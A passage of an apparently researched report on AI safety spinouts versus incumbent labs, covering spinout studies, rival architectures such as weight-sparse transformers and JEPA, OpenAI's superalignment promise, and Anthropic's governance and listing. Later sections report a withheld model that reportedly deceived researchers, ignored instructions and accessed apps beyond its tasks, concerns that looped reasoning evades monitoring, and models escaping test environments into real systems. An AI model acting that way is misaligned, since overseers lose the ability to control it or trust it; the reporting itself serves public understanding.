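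Spinouts were also more likely than the other newcomers to survive from one year to the next. Ventures backed by an established company had no such advantage. This is the closest these studies come to comparing spinouts with separate units, but the comparison is weak because the backed ventures supplied only a few dozen of the 1,180 yearly records and included joint ventures as well as subsidiaries. Spinouts could also outlast other newcomers and still have poor odds, since most of the disk-drive start-ups that Christensen counted failed.

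A later study of disk drives by Franco and Filson (2006) makes the role of inheritance less certain. According to Klepper and Thompson, it found no tendency for spinouts from technically stronger parents to last longer, and those spinouts may even have closed sooner. Agarwal and colleagues had shown that strong parents had strong spinouts and that technically strong firms survived longer, but had not tested the direct link between a parent's technology and its spinout's survival.

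They also found that firms good at technology but slow to use it produced more spinouts, as did firms quick to enter new markets but weaker in technology. They argue that firms strong in both should keep more of their inventors, because employees see their ideas reach the market. Their estimates support this only weakly, since a firm strongest in both would have been only slightly less likely to produce a spinout than a firm strongest in one and weakest in the other.

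Famous spinouts are a poor guide to how spinouts usually do, because people remember the ones that survived. We can't learn from Intel's history how many people left a chip company over a technical dispute and turned out to be wrong. The better studies avoid the worst of this survivorship bias. Agarwal and colleagues included every firm that made disk drives, however small. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, used production records for every company that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966.

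But such records include only companies that made a product. They omit teams that left their employer and spent their money without finishing one, which could easily happen to people who leave to develop an unproven AI design. The people who leave and find investors may also be unusually able, so their companies' better survival doesn't prove that they would have achieved less at the old firm with the same money and freedom.

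### The companies that left Xerox

In the 1970s, researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory invented much of modern desktop computing. Over the two decades from 1979, 35 new companies took technology out of Xerox's laboratories. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes six of them, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample.

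Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking system at PARC, grew impatient with Xerox's indecision and left in 1979 to found 3Com. Xerox licensed four patents to him for $1,000. Adobe's founders left Xerox after arguing for more than a year over whether to make its software for printing fonts an open standard. In June 2000, the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at roughly $13 billion. Technology shares had peaked only months earlier, so the comparison favours 3Com and Adobe.

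Other companies did badly with promising technology. Metaphor, whose software let office workers search large databases without a programmer, sold complete systems through its own sales force, much as Xerox did. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than its investors had put in. LiveWorks, which made an electronic whiteboard that people in different places could use together, closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

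Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that the successful companies did well by finding a new way to make money from the technology. Adobe's founders had planned to sell whole publishing systems until Apple's Steve Jobs asked to license only the software. At Xerox, the same software would probably have remained a small part of a large machine. This is a plausible reading of six histories, but anyone who already knows that a company succeeded can always find something in its business plan to explain why.

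*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) covers all 35 companies. The larger Xerox's initial stake in a company, the worse the company tended to perform. Companies with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and those with a chief executive from inside Xerox did worse. Chesbrough attributes this to how Xerox managed the companies rather than to its ownership as such. Interviews suggested that Xerox kept them looking for opportunities close to its own business, while outside investors encouraged a wider search. But Xerox may also have kept larger stakes in companies that suited its existing products and had less room to grow. Documentum, which sold document-management software, did well even though Xerox owned more than 30% of it when it went public in 1996.

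These results favour a clean break over a company that the parent still directs, but they don't imply that more breaks are always better. In *Repeated Innovations and Excessive Spin-Offs*, Mella-Barral and Sabourian (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that firms competing to innovate set up too many separate companies for ideas far from their own technology, especially when an industry is young and has few firms.

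### What counted as success

None of these studies measured whether a new technology was safer than the one it replaced. The disk-drive studies measured companies' success by their survival, the storage density of their drives and how early they introduced new sizes. The wider research that Klepper and Thompson review includes medical devices, where safety matters, but it measured spinouts' success by survival, market share, product range, time taken to attract venture capital, and investors' valuations. The closest example to a safety dispute in their case histories is Olds Motor Works, where Ransom Olds and the owners clashed partly over whether to improve manufacturing to reduce defects in the cars.

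A spinout's freedom to change its plans is an advantage by these measures but could be a drawback for safety. The founders of SynOptics left Xerox to run Ethernet over fibre-optic cable. They soon found a better business running it over copper wire that IBM's customers had already installed, and largely gave up on fibre. The change made the company a success, and nobody had reason to regret it. If people left an AI lab to build a safer design and then found that an ordinary language model sold better, their investors would probably want them to switch too.

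## Which rival designs have large AI firms funded, and which have they dropped?

Large AI companies have funded research on quite a few unusual designs, some of them intended to make AI safer. The table compares seven projects by their purpose, their resources and whether they reached the company's main models. One of them, superalignment, was a research programme rather than a new design.

| Project | Main purpose | Known resources | In the main models? |
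|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units (Anthropic, 2022) | Safety | Experimental models | No public sign |
| JEPA (Meta, 2022–2025) | Ability | Several years of work at its research lab | No |
| Superalignment (OpenAI, 2023–2024) | Safety | A promise of 20% of its computing power, reportedly not kept | Not a design |
| Learned memory (Google, 2024–2025) | Ability | Published tests with up to 1.3 billion parameters | No public sign |
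| Gemini Diffusion (Google, 2025) | Speed | Not published | Shown as a separate experiment |
| Weight-sparse transformers (OpenAI, 2025) | Safety | Six authors and small models | No |
| Recurrent depth (OpenAI, 2026) | Efficiency | Not published | Yes, reportedly |

Recurrent depth is the only rival design that seems to have reached a leading model. It saves computing power, but safety researchers worried that it would make the model harder to monitor.

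### Networks with most of their connections removed

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons do several unrelated jobs, so people can rarely trace how the model reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with far fewer connections to trace. All six authors worked at OpenAI. Their method looks for the weights $W$, which are the strengths of the connections, that solve

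$$\min_W \ \text{loss}(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert W \rVert_0 \le k$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert_0$ is the number of weights that aren't zero. After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the connections and gradually lowers $k$. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

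The researchers then wrote 20 simple Python coding tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it alone. They allowed a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% every time. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

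One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. The network then locates the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit alone can do the task almost perfectly, and removing it makes the network do badly.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and closes two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal, and it did make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, because they used their explanation to predict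 a mistake they hadn't seen. But interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to use. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a comparable sparse one would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. This is partly because of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its matrix-multiplication circuits, but only about 60 trillion with everything else. The matrix-multiplication circuits need solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's few useful weights are scattered among zeros.

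Lock-in doesn't explain much about OpenAI's decision not to build its products from sparse networks. Gao and colleagues argue that these networks would be less efficient than dense ones even on chips designed for them, because the extra wiring takes up space. They write that these models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A spinout would face the same costs with less money, so we can learn little about incumbents in particular from the decision.

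OpenAI funded the work for safety reasons. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company called it "a very ambitious bet" and said that understanding a model's workings could give early warning of unsafe behaviour. It planned to try larger models, look for more efficient ways to train them, and extract sparse circuits from existing models. Gao and colleagues had started on the last of these by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had appeared and used a bridge to transfer the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A company could train a sparse partner that covered only an important subject, such as deception, and leave its main product unchanged.

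OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a larger version since. Other researchers examined its sparse model in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), and found that they could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), as of November 2026 nobody had found a reliable way to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models have thousands of times more.

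OpenAI has also continued to study its ordinary models. Less than three weeks after announcing the sparse circuits, it published Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Dan Mossing had also worked on the sparse transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to break down a finished model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. In 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a start-up that investigates why AI models behave as they do. The company seems willing to spend heavily on understanding models only if it already sells them.

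Anthropic had tried something similar in 2022, when its researchers replaced a standard function inside the transformer with a "softmax linear unit", which lets the most active neurons suppress the others. People could then make sense of about 60% of the neurons they looked at, up from about 35%, and the model performed about as well as before. Cost wasn't the obstacle this time. The researchers suspected that the change made some concepts easier to find by hiding others more deeply, and Anthropic's interpretability team later concentrated on using sparse autoencoders to interpret ordinary models.

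### Google's faster writing and longer memory

In May 2025 Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes 1,000 tokens in 1,000 steps, one after another. A diffusion model might need only 50 rounds, since it can fill in many tokens at once. Google reported 1,479 tokens a second after a delay of 0.84 seconds, so a 1,000-token answer would take about a second and a half.

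Google compared its diffusion model with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its small, cheap models. The two were about equally good at programming, but on a test of graduate-level science the diffusion model scored 40.4% and Flash-Lite scored 56.5%. Google promoted the diffusion model for its speed, called it experimental and offered access through a waiting list. It didn't present Gemini 3, its flagship that November, as a diffusion model. Google has many customers who are programmers, which gives it a commercial reason to keep working on faster text generation, whether or not diffusion makes a model any safer.

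Google's researchers have also tried to give models a memory that learns during use. In a design called Titans, which they published at the end of 2024, the memory is a small neural network inside the larger one. In simplified form, it changes with each new piece of text $x_t$ according to

$$M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} - \theta\,\nabla \ell(M_{t-1};\, x_t)$$

$M_t$ stands for the memory's weights, and $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicts what should go with the new text. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how to reduce that error, and it is large when the text is surprising. $\theta$ sets how fast the memory learns, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it forgets. When the model reads a detective novel, the memory should change a lot at the sentence that names the murderer and barely at one that repeats a known fact.

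In November 2025, the team extended this work with nested learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. The slow ones are meant to preserve old knowledge while the fast ones take in new information. Their test model, Hope, did better than transformers of the same size on several language tests, but the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. That same month, Google still described Gemini 3 Pro as a transformer. Gemini could still have a learned memory, because engineers can put one inside a transformer.

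This work is meant to make models more capable, and it could easily make them less safe. A lab tests a model before releasing it, but if the model's weights keep changing afterwards, customers will soon be using something the lab has never tested.

### A new architecture in OpenAI's main model

In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described reports, first published by The Information, that OpenAI's new flagship GPT-6 Astra used a more efficient architecture with "recurrent depth". A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. If it has 50 layers and uses them twice, it does 100 layers' worth of computation but stores the weights of only 50.

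Safety researchers worried that the model would do more of its reasoning in these loops and less in words that people can monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to the alarm and said OpenAI had limited the loops to keep the model's reasoning readable.

The change may matter less than it first seemed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that computes more before each token may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that the loops don't build up a hidden memory over a whole task, and that further loops eventually stop helping. It still describes the change as a step towards more opaque reasoning.

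If the reports are right, an established lab can change the architecture of its main product when this saves money. The looped transformer was easy to adopt because it runs on the same chips, still learns to predict text, and can be used by customers as before. Safety also seems to have influenced the design somewhat, since Pachocki's account implies that OpenAI gave up some efficiency for readable reasoning. But safety only limited a change that OpenAI was making for other reasons.

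### How Meta turned from JEPA to language models

Meta is the best example of a large company with a real alternative in its own laboratory. LeCun founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013 and ran it until 2018, when he became the company's chief AI scientist. He had unusual freedom, and argued in public for years that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, even while Meta was building them. FAIR published versions of JEPA for images in 2023 and for video in 2024, followed by V-JEPA 2 in June 2025.

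Meta mainly wanted more capable AI from this work, particularly for robots, although LeCun also expected the design to be safer.

Meta's Llama 4 language models disappointed many developers in April 2025. In June, within days of releasing V-JEPA 2, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired language-model researchers from its competitors on very high salaries. FAIR became part of the division, and LeCun now reported to Wang.

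In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected FAIR as well as product and infrastructure teams, but not the new group building the next language models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to found his own company.

His explanation is fairly generous to Meta. In his announcement he thanked Mark Zuckerberg and other executives for supporting the research, and said many of its uses lay outside Meta's business. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had liked the work on world models, but that the people hired for the new division were convinced language models were the way forward. He told MIT Technology Review that FAIR had done its research well but Meta had been less good at turning it into products. He thought closing FAIR's robotics group had been a strategic mistake. Robots were the most obvious use for V-JEPA 2, so the closure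 left the design with fewer supporters inside the company.

In August 2025 Wang told staff that FAIR would supply ideas for the main language-model group to test at larger scale. He explained the October cuts by saying that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. Meta didn't say that it was abandoning FAIR, and neither of Wang's statements was about whether JEPA works. But a lab whose job is to supply ideas for language models has little reason to develop a replacement for them.

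Meta's case looks a lot like Polaroid and its digital camera, but the motive was different. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, so JEPA put very little of its revenue at risk. Fear of cannibalising its own products therefore can't explain much of what Meta did.

Meta's response also fits poorly with Wiblin's suggestion that a company that is already losing might gamble on a different method. Meta was behind, had plenty of money, and employed Yann LeCun, who had invented a well-known alternative called JEPA, but it spent more on the same method as the leaders. Its executives may have thought catching up was safer than starting again, or they may not have believed LeCun. A company that falls behind is under pressure to show results quickly, and JEPA wasn't likely to produce a competitor to ChatGPT within a year.

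### Research that had to compete with ChatGPT

OpenAI reacted to competition in much the same way. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to language models. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing power. Those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to find out whether an idea worked.

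Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the development of OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026. He said he wanted "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He hoped to work on continual learning, which would let a model take in new information without losing what it has already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that the company had refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this had ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

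Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. This resembles the situation in Klepper and Thompson's theory, where a manager leaves once the disagreement about strategy is large enough. We can't tell from the dispute which of them was right. Pachocki may have been protecting ChatGPT, but an executive with no product to protect might also have rejected an idea that seemed unlikely to work.

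Tworek later gave broader reasons in a podcast interview. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he thinks all the major labs are improving the same transformer technology and selling products that most people can't tell apart. He blames the race for the best model, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers are afraid to risk their jobs. A well-funded spinout that paid similar salaries would also have this last problem.

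But his description is too sweeping, because one incumbent's refusal doesn't mean that they would all refuse. Google published its work on nested learning, which has much the same goal as continual learning, two months before he left OpenAI. Tworek's research also wasn't about safety, and like Google's learned memory, a model that kept learning after release could be harder to test.

OpenAI disputes that it neglected research. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and the employees could both be right, because long-term research can include much work on language models, and Chen didn't say how much went to anything else.

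OpenAI was more open about ending Sora, a video generator it had once promoted as a step towards simulating the physical world. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that the head of Sora left in April 2026, weeks after the company announced plans to discontinue support. The Next Web's commentary on the departures, *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, says that OpenAI was cutting exploratory projects and concentrating on revenue, as large technology companies tend to do when they need to grow.

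### The promise of 20%

OpenAI had once tried to protect safety research from this kind of competition. In July 2023 it announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of making AI that is much smarter than people do what people intend. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human safety researcher and have it do much of the work. That wouldn't have required a rival design, but the promise is useful evidence of whether a lab will reserve resources for safety when its products also need them.

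The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was for a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units that year and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 by 2026. The safety team's 20 units would then be 2.5% of the total, even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have given its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, nearly half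 the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August.

OpenAI said at the time that it was bringing the team's work more fully into the rest of its research. It made a similar change in 2026, when it put its safety and research teams under one leader and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second such reorganisation in less than two years. Safety staff who work closely with the model builders may find it easier to influence them, but combining the teams makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the company spends on safety.

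Some of the research survived. In 2024 Leo Gao published work on sparse autoencoders with Sutskever and Leike, and the following year he led the study of weight-sparse transformers. OpenAI has also kept the superalignment team's original goal. In September 2026 Pachocki was counting on automated alignment researchers to solve the problem, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. He also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, but wasn't prioritising this because automated safety research and AI that improves itself were more urgent. So OpenAI lets safety affect which abilities it develops, though the same choice is also meant to speed up AI development in general.

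OpenAI's superalignment team had a structure that O'Reilly and Tushman would probably have approved of. It was a separate unit, and one of its leaders was the company's chief scientist and a board member, but the team still didn't get the chips. A public promise didn't help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company was keeping it.

### Withholding a model and changing its design

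On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed the decision to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, who said that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

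This decision probably cost OpenAI a fair amount. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, the kind of ability customers pay for. OpenAI was also in a close race with Google and Anthropic. A company that cared only about its next quarter might have released the model with a few extra filters. The decision counts against the view that competition always forces companies to set safety aside.

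Some of the cost would have arisen anyway. An agent that ignores instructions and opens apps without permission is dangerous and also a bad product, and a serious accident could have driven customers away. The Information reported that OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, so its managers had recent evidence of the risk.

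Withholding a model is also a very different sacrifice from changing its design. OpenAI lost some of what it had spent on one version, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and use the same chips, staff and methods to train a replacement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay lasted weeks, and the company already had a good idea of what the next model could do.

If OpenAI rebuilt its main product as a Scientist AI, it would have to pay for the new system before knowing whether it worked, while its competitors kept improving their language models. The extra cost might also be permanent, as with a weight-sparse model, which would be at least 100 times more expensive to run. A company could sensibly accept a two-month delay but refuse a permanent disadvantage.

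The two decisions also depend on different beliefs about safety. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests found something wrong. A company that catches a problem this way may well conclude that its present approach works. The argument for a different design is that the tests will eventually miss something, and OpenAI would have to act on that argument before it had an example of this happening.

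Pachocki seems to accept part of this. He wrote in September that monitoring models' written reasoning was becoming less effective, and that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. He proposed more alignment research, slower scaling and international coordination, all of which would leave OpenAI still building language models.

### What the labs don't publish

These companies don't publish most of their research or say what they spend on each project. Pachocki based his forecast of self-improving AI on "internal results" that readers couldn't see, and Chen didn't name the hundreds of projects he mentioned. A lab could have tested something like Scientist AI on a small model, found that it didn't work and never told anyone.

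The published cases may also make the labs seem more conservative than they are. A company has good reason to publish a design it doesn't plan to sell and to keep quiet about one that gives it an advantage. Recurrent depth became public because somebody talked to a journalist. Labs could be using other changes now without anyone outside knowing.

Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the absence of safer designs. A lab that had rebuilt its main model to make it easier to verify would want customers and regulators to know, and would need to publish a good deal of evidence to convince them. Secrecy is more plausible for small experiments, because a lab gains little from announcing them and might help its competitors by doing so.

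## What became of the labs founded by people who left?

Sutskever started a company after leaving OpenAI, and LeCun started one after leaving Meta. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI several years earlier. The table compares these three labs with two smaller spinouts, Conjecture and Metis Reasoning, and with LawZero, whose founder came from a university.

| Organisation | Founders came from | Stated reason for leaving | Different design? | Money | Published results | Late 2026 |
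|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | Safety, and how to run a lab | No | $65 billion in May 2026, $107.3 billion in November | Leading models, much safety research | Public company worth over $1 trillion |
| Conjecture (2022) | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | To work on AI safety as a company | Yes, on paper | Roughly $10 million in 2022 | Essays and early research | No sign of a working system |
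| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI, plus one investor | To build safe AI without product deadlines | Unknown | Over $7 billion | None | First model rumoured, no sign of a release |
| LawZero (2025) | A university | Did not leave a lab | Yes | Over $35 million, then a promise of up to C$300 million | Theory | Preparing experiments |
| AMI Labs (2025) | Meta | Language models are a dead end | Yes | $1.03 billion | Builds on JEPA models from Meta | Research |
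| Metis Reasoning (2026) | Google DeepMind | Scaling crowds out other research | Yes, according to its founder | Still raising its first large round | A white paper | Prototype |

These are well-known cases, not a full count. A table like this would omit researchers who left a lab to pursue an unusual design but never found an investor.

### Leaving over safety and keeping the design

Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible AI company since its founders left OpenAI to form it in 2021, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But the founders did not object to language models, and like the founders of the disk-drive spinouts, they took their old employer's technical habits with them. At least four of them had co-written the 2020 OpenAI paper that set out the scaling laws. Amodei told Fortune in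 2023 that the group had believed at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this alone wouldn't make them safe.

Anthropic justifies working at the frontier by arguing that somebody will soon build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, so it is better if some of the leading developers take the dangers seriously. It also argues that safety researchers need the best models, because some problems, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, appear only in fairly capable ones. Training such models costs billions, so the company has to sell them, and its sales give it some influence over governments and competitors.

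The argument depends on how much another strong competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist. If its research and example cut this risk by a quarter, but the extra competition raises it by a third, the result is

$$0.20 \times \left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) \times \left(1+\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.20$$

and the company has made no difference. Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who agree about the dangers can therefore disagree completely about whether Anthropic should exist.

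A spinout whose design can't yet compete with language models adds little to the race, so this objection hardly applies to it. The objection would apply to Safe Superintelligence or AMI Labs if their designs proved more capable than everyone else's.

### What Anthropic did differently

Anthropic's best-known change to training is constitutional AI, which it introduced in 2022. Developers usually pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. In constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings of harmfulness.

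Anyone can read Anthropic's principles, which is an improvement on thousands of unexplained human preferences. But training still only makes good behaviour more likely. It also doesn't remove the second danger Bengio and colleagues describe, because a model trained to score well with an AI judge is still learning to choose words for their effect. Anthropic changed a later stage of training but kept the transformer, pretraining and the role of an agent.

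Anthropic's interpretability research is probably a larger contribution. In 2024 its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. When they artificially strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the model used the concept they had found. But it doesn't show that they had found every concept that matters, and a safety argument based on inspecting the model would require finding nearly all of them.

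Anthropic also set up unusual governance. It is a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose a majority of the board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in 2026. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling the company's managers on safety, so nobody can say how much protection it gives.

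Promises have proved easier to change than the corporate structure. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In a new version in February 2026, it dropped the firm commitment to stop on its own, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. That argument may well be right, but it already applied when Anthropic made the promise. OpenAI similarly did not keep its promise of computing power for superalignment, although Anthropic at least announced its change.

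### From $124 million to a record stock listing

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion, more than 500 times as much, at a valuation of $965 billion. The new investors got less than 7% of the company. That valuation exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing.

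Anthropic listed on November 19. It sold shares at $83, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) also reports a private sale of $26 billion at the same price, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, but fell to about $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

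Opinions about the company's value vary widely. In October, the research firm New Constructs had suggested that it might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its value at the offer price. This matters for safety because anyone who paid $83 a share is counting on growth. Managers who slowed down for safety, or gave up a profitable model for an untested design, would have to explain a falling share price to far more people than before. The trust was designed for this situation but hasn't yet faced a serious test.

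The listing also brought an organised protest. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before, accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build AI that improves itself. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also signed, explaining in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it objected to the gap between the company's branding and conduct.

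The signatories are an odd coalition. Soares thinks that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whereas Guillaume Verdon is known for arguing that AI should develop as fast as possible. Several others run their own AI companies. They can agree that the branding is misleading without agreeing on what a safe company would do, and the statement doesn't propose another design. The statement does suggest that Anthropic is losing some of the goodwill it started with. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes the company as losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

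### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in 2026 because he expected it to be more careful, according to *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). On September 8 of that year, he announced he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

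Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon thinks researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

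Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct up to September, especially as he had been there for only four months. It is better evidence of how a well-informed person expects the incentives to affect the company, particularly since he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

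Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence, and no clear sign that one was on the way. If Anthropic's own head of alignment science says this, its customers and critics can't reasonably treat its present methods as a solution. His reply makes the case for exploring a different design much stronger, though it doesn't show that one would do better.

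Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that it can act on the risk because it is at the frontier. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". During the summer, the company had paused some of its tests after its models escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

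OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar escapes about a week apart. Anthropic was founded for safety, yet it had much the same accident as OpenAI, the lab its founders left, as one would expect if the accidents come from the design both companies share and the way they use it. But two incidents are a small sample, and other developers may have had escapes that they didn't notice or report.

Coxon left without starting a lab. Other former employees try to improve how humans supervise existing models. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a new nonprofit that wants to keep people at the centre of this work rather than hand it to other AI systems. This is difficult because AI overseers are faster than people, and some studies suggest they are already better at finding a model's weaknesses.

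### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after taking part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. He said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and the investor Daniel Gross. The company planned to have one goal and one product, and to avoid the short-term commercial pressure that other labs face. In *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recalls the company's promise to advance safety and ability together and to "scale in peace".

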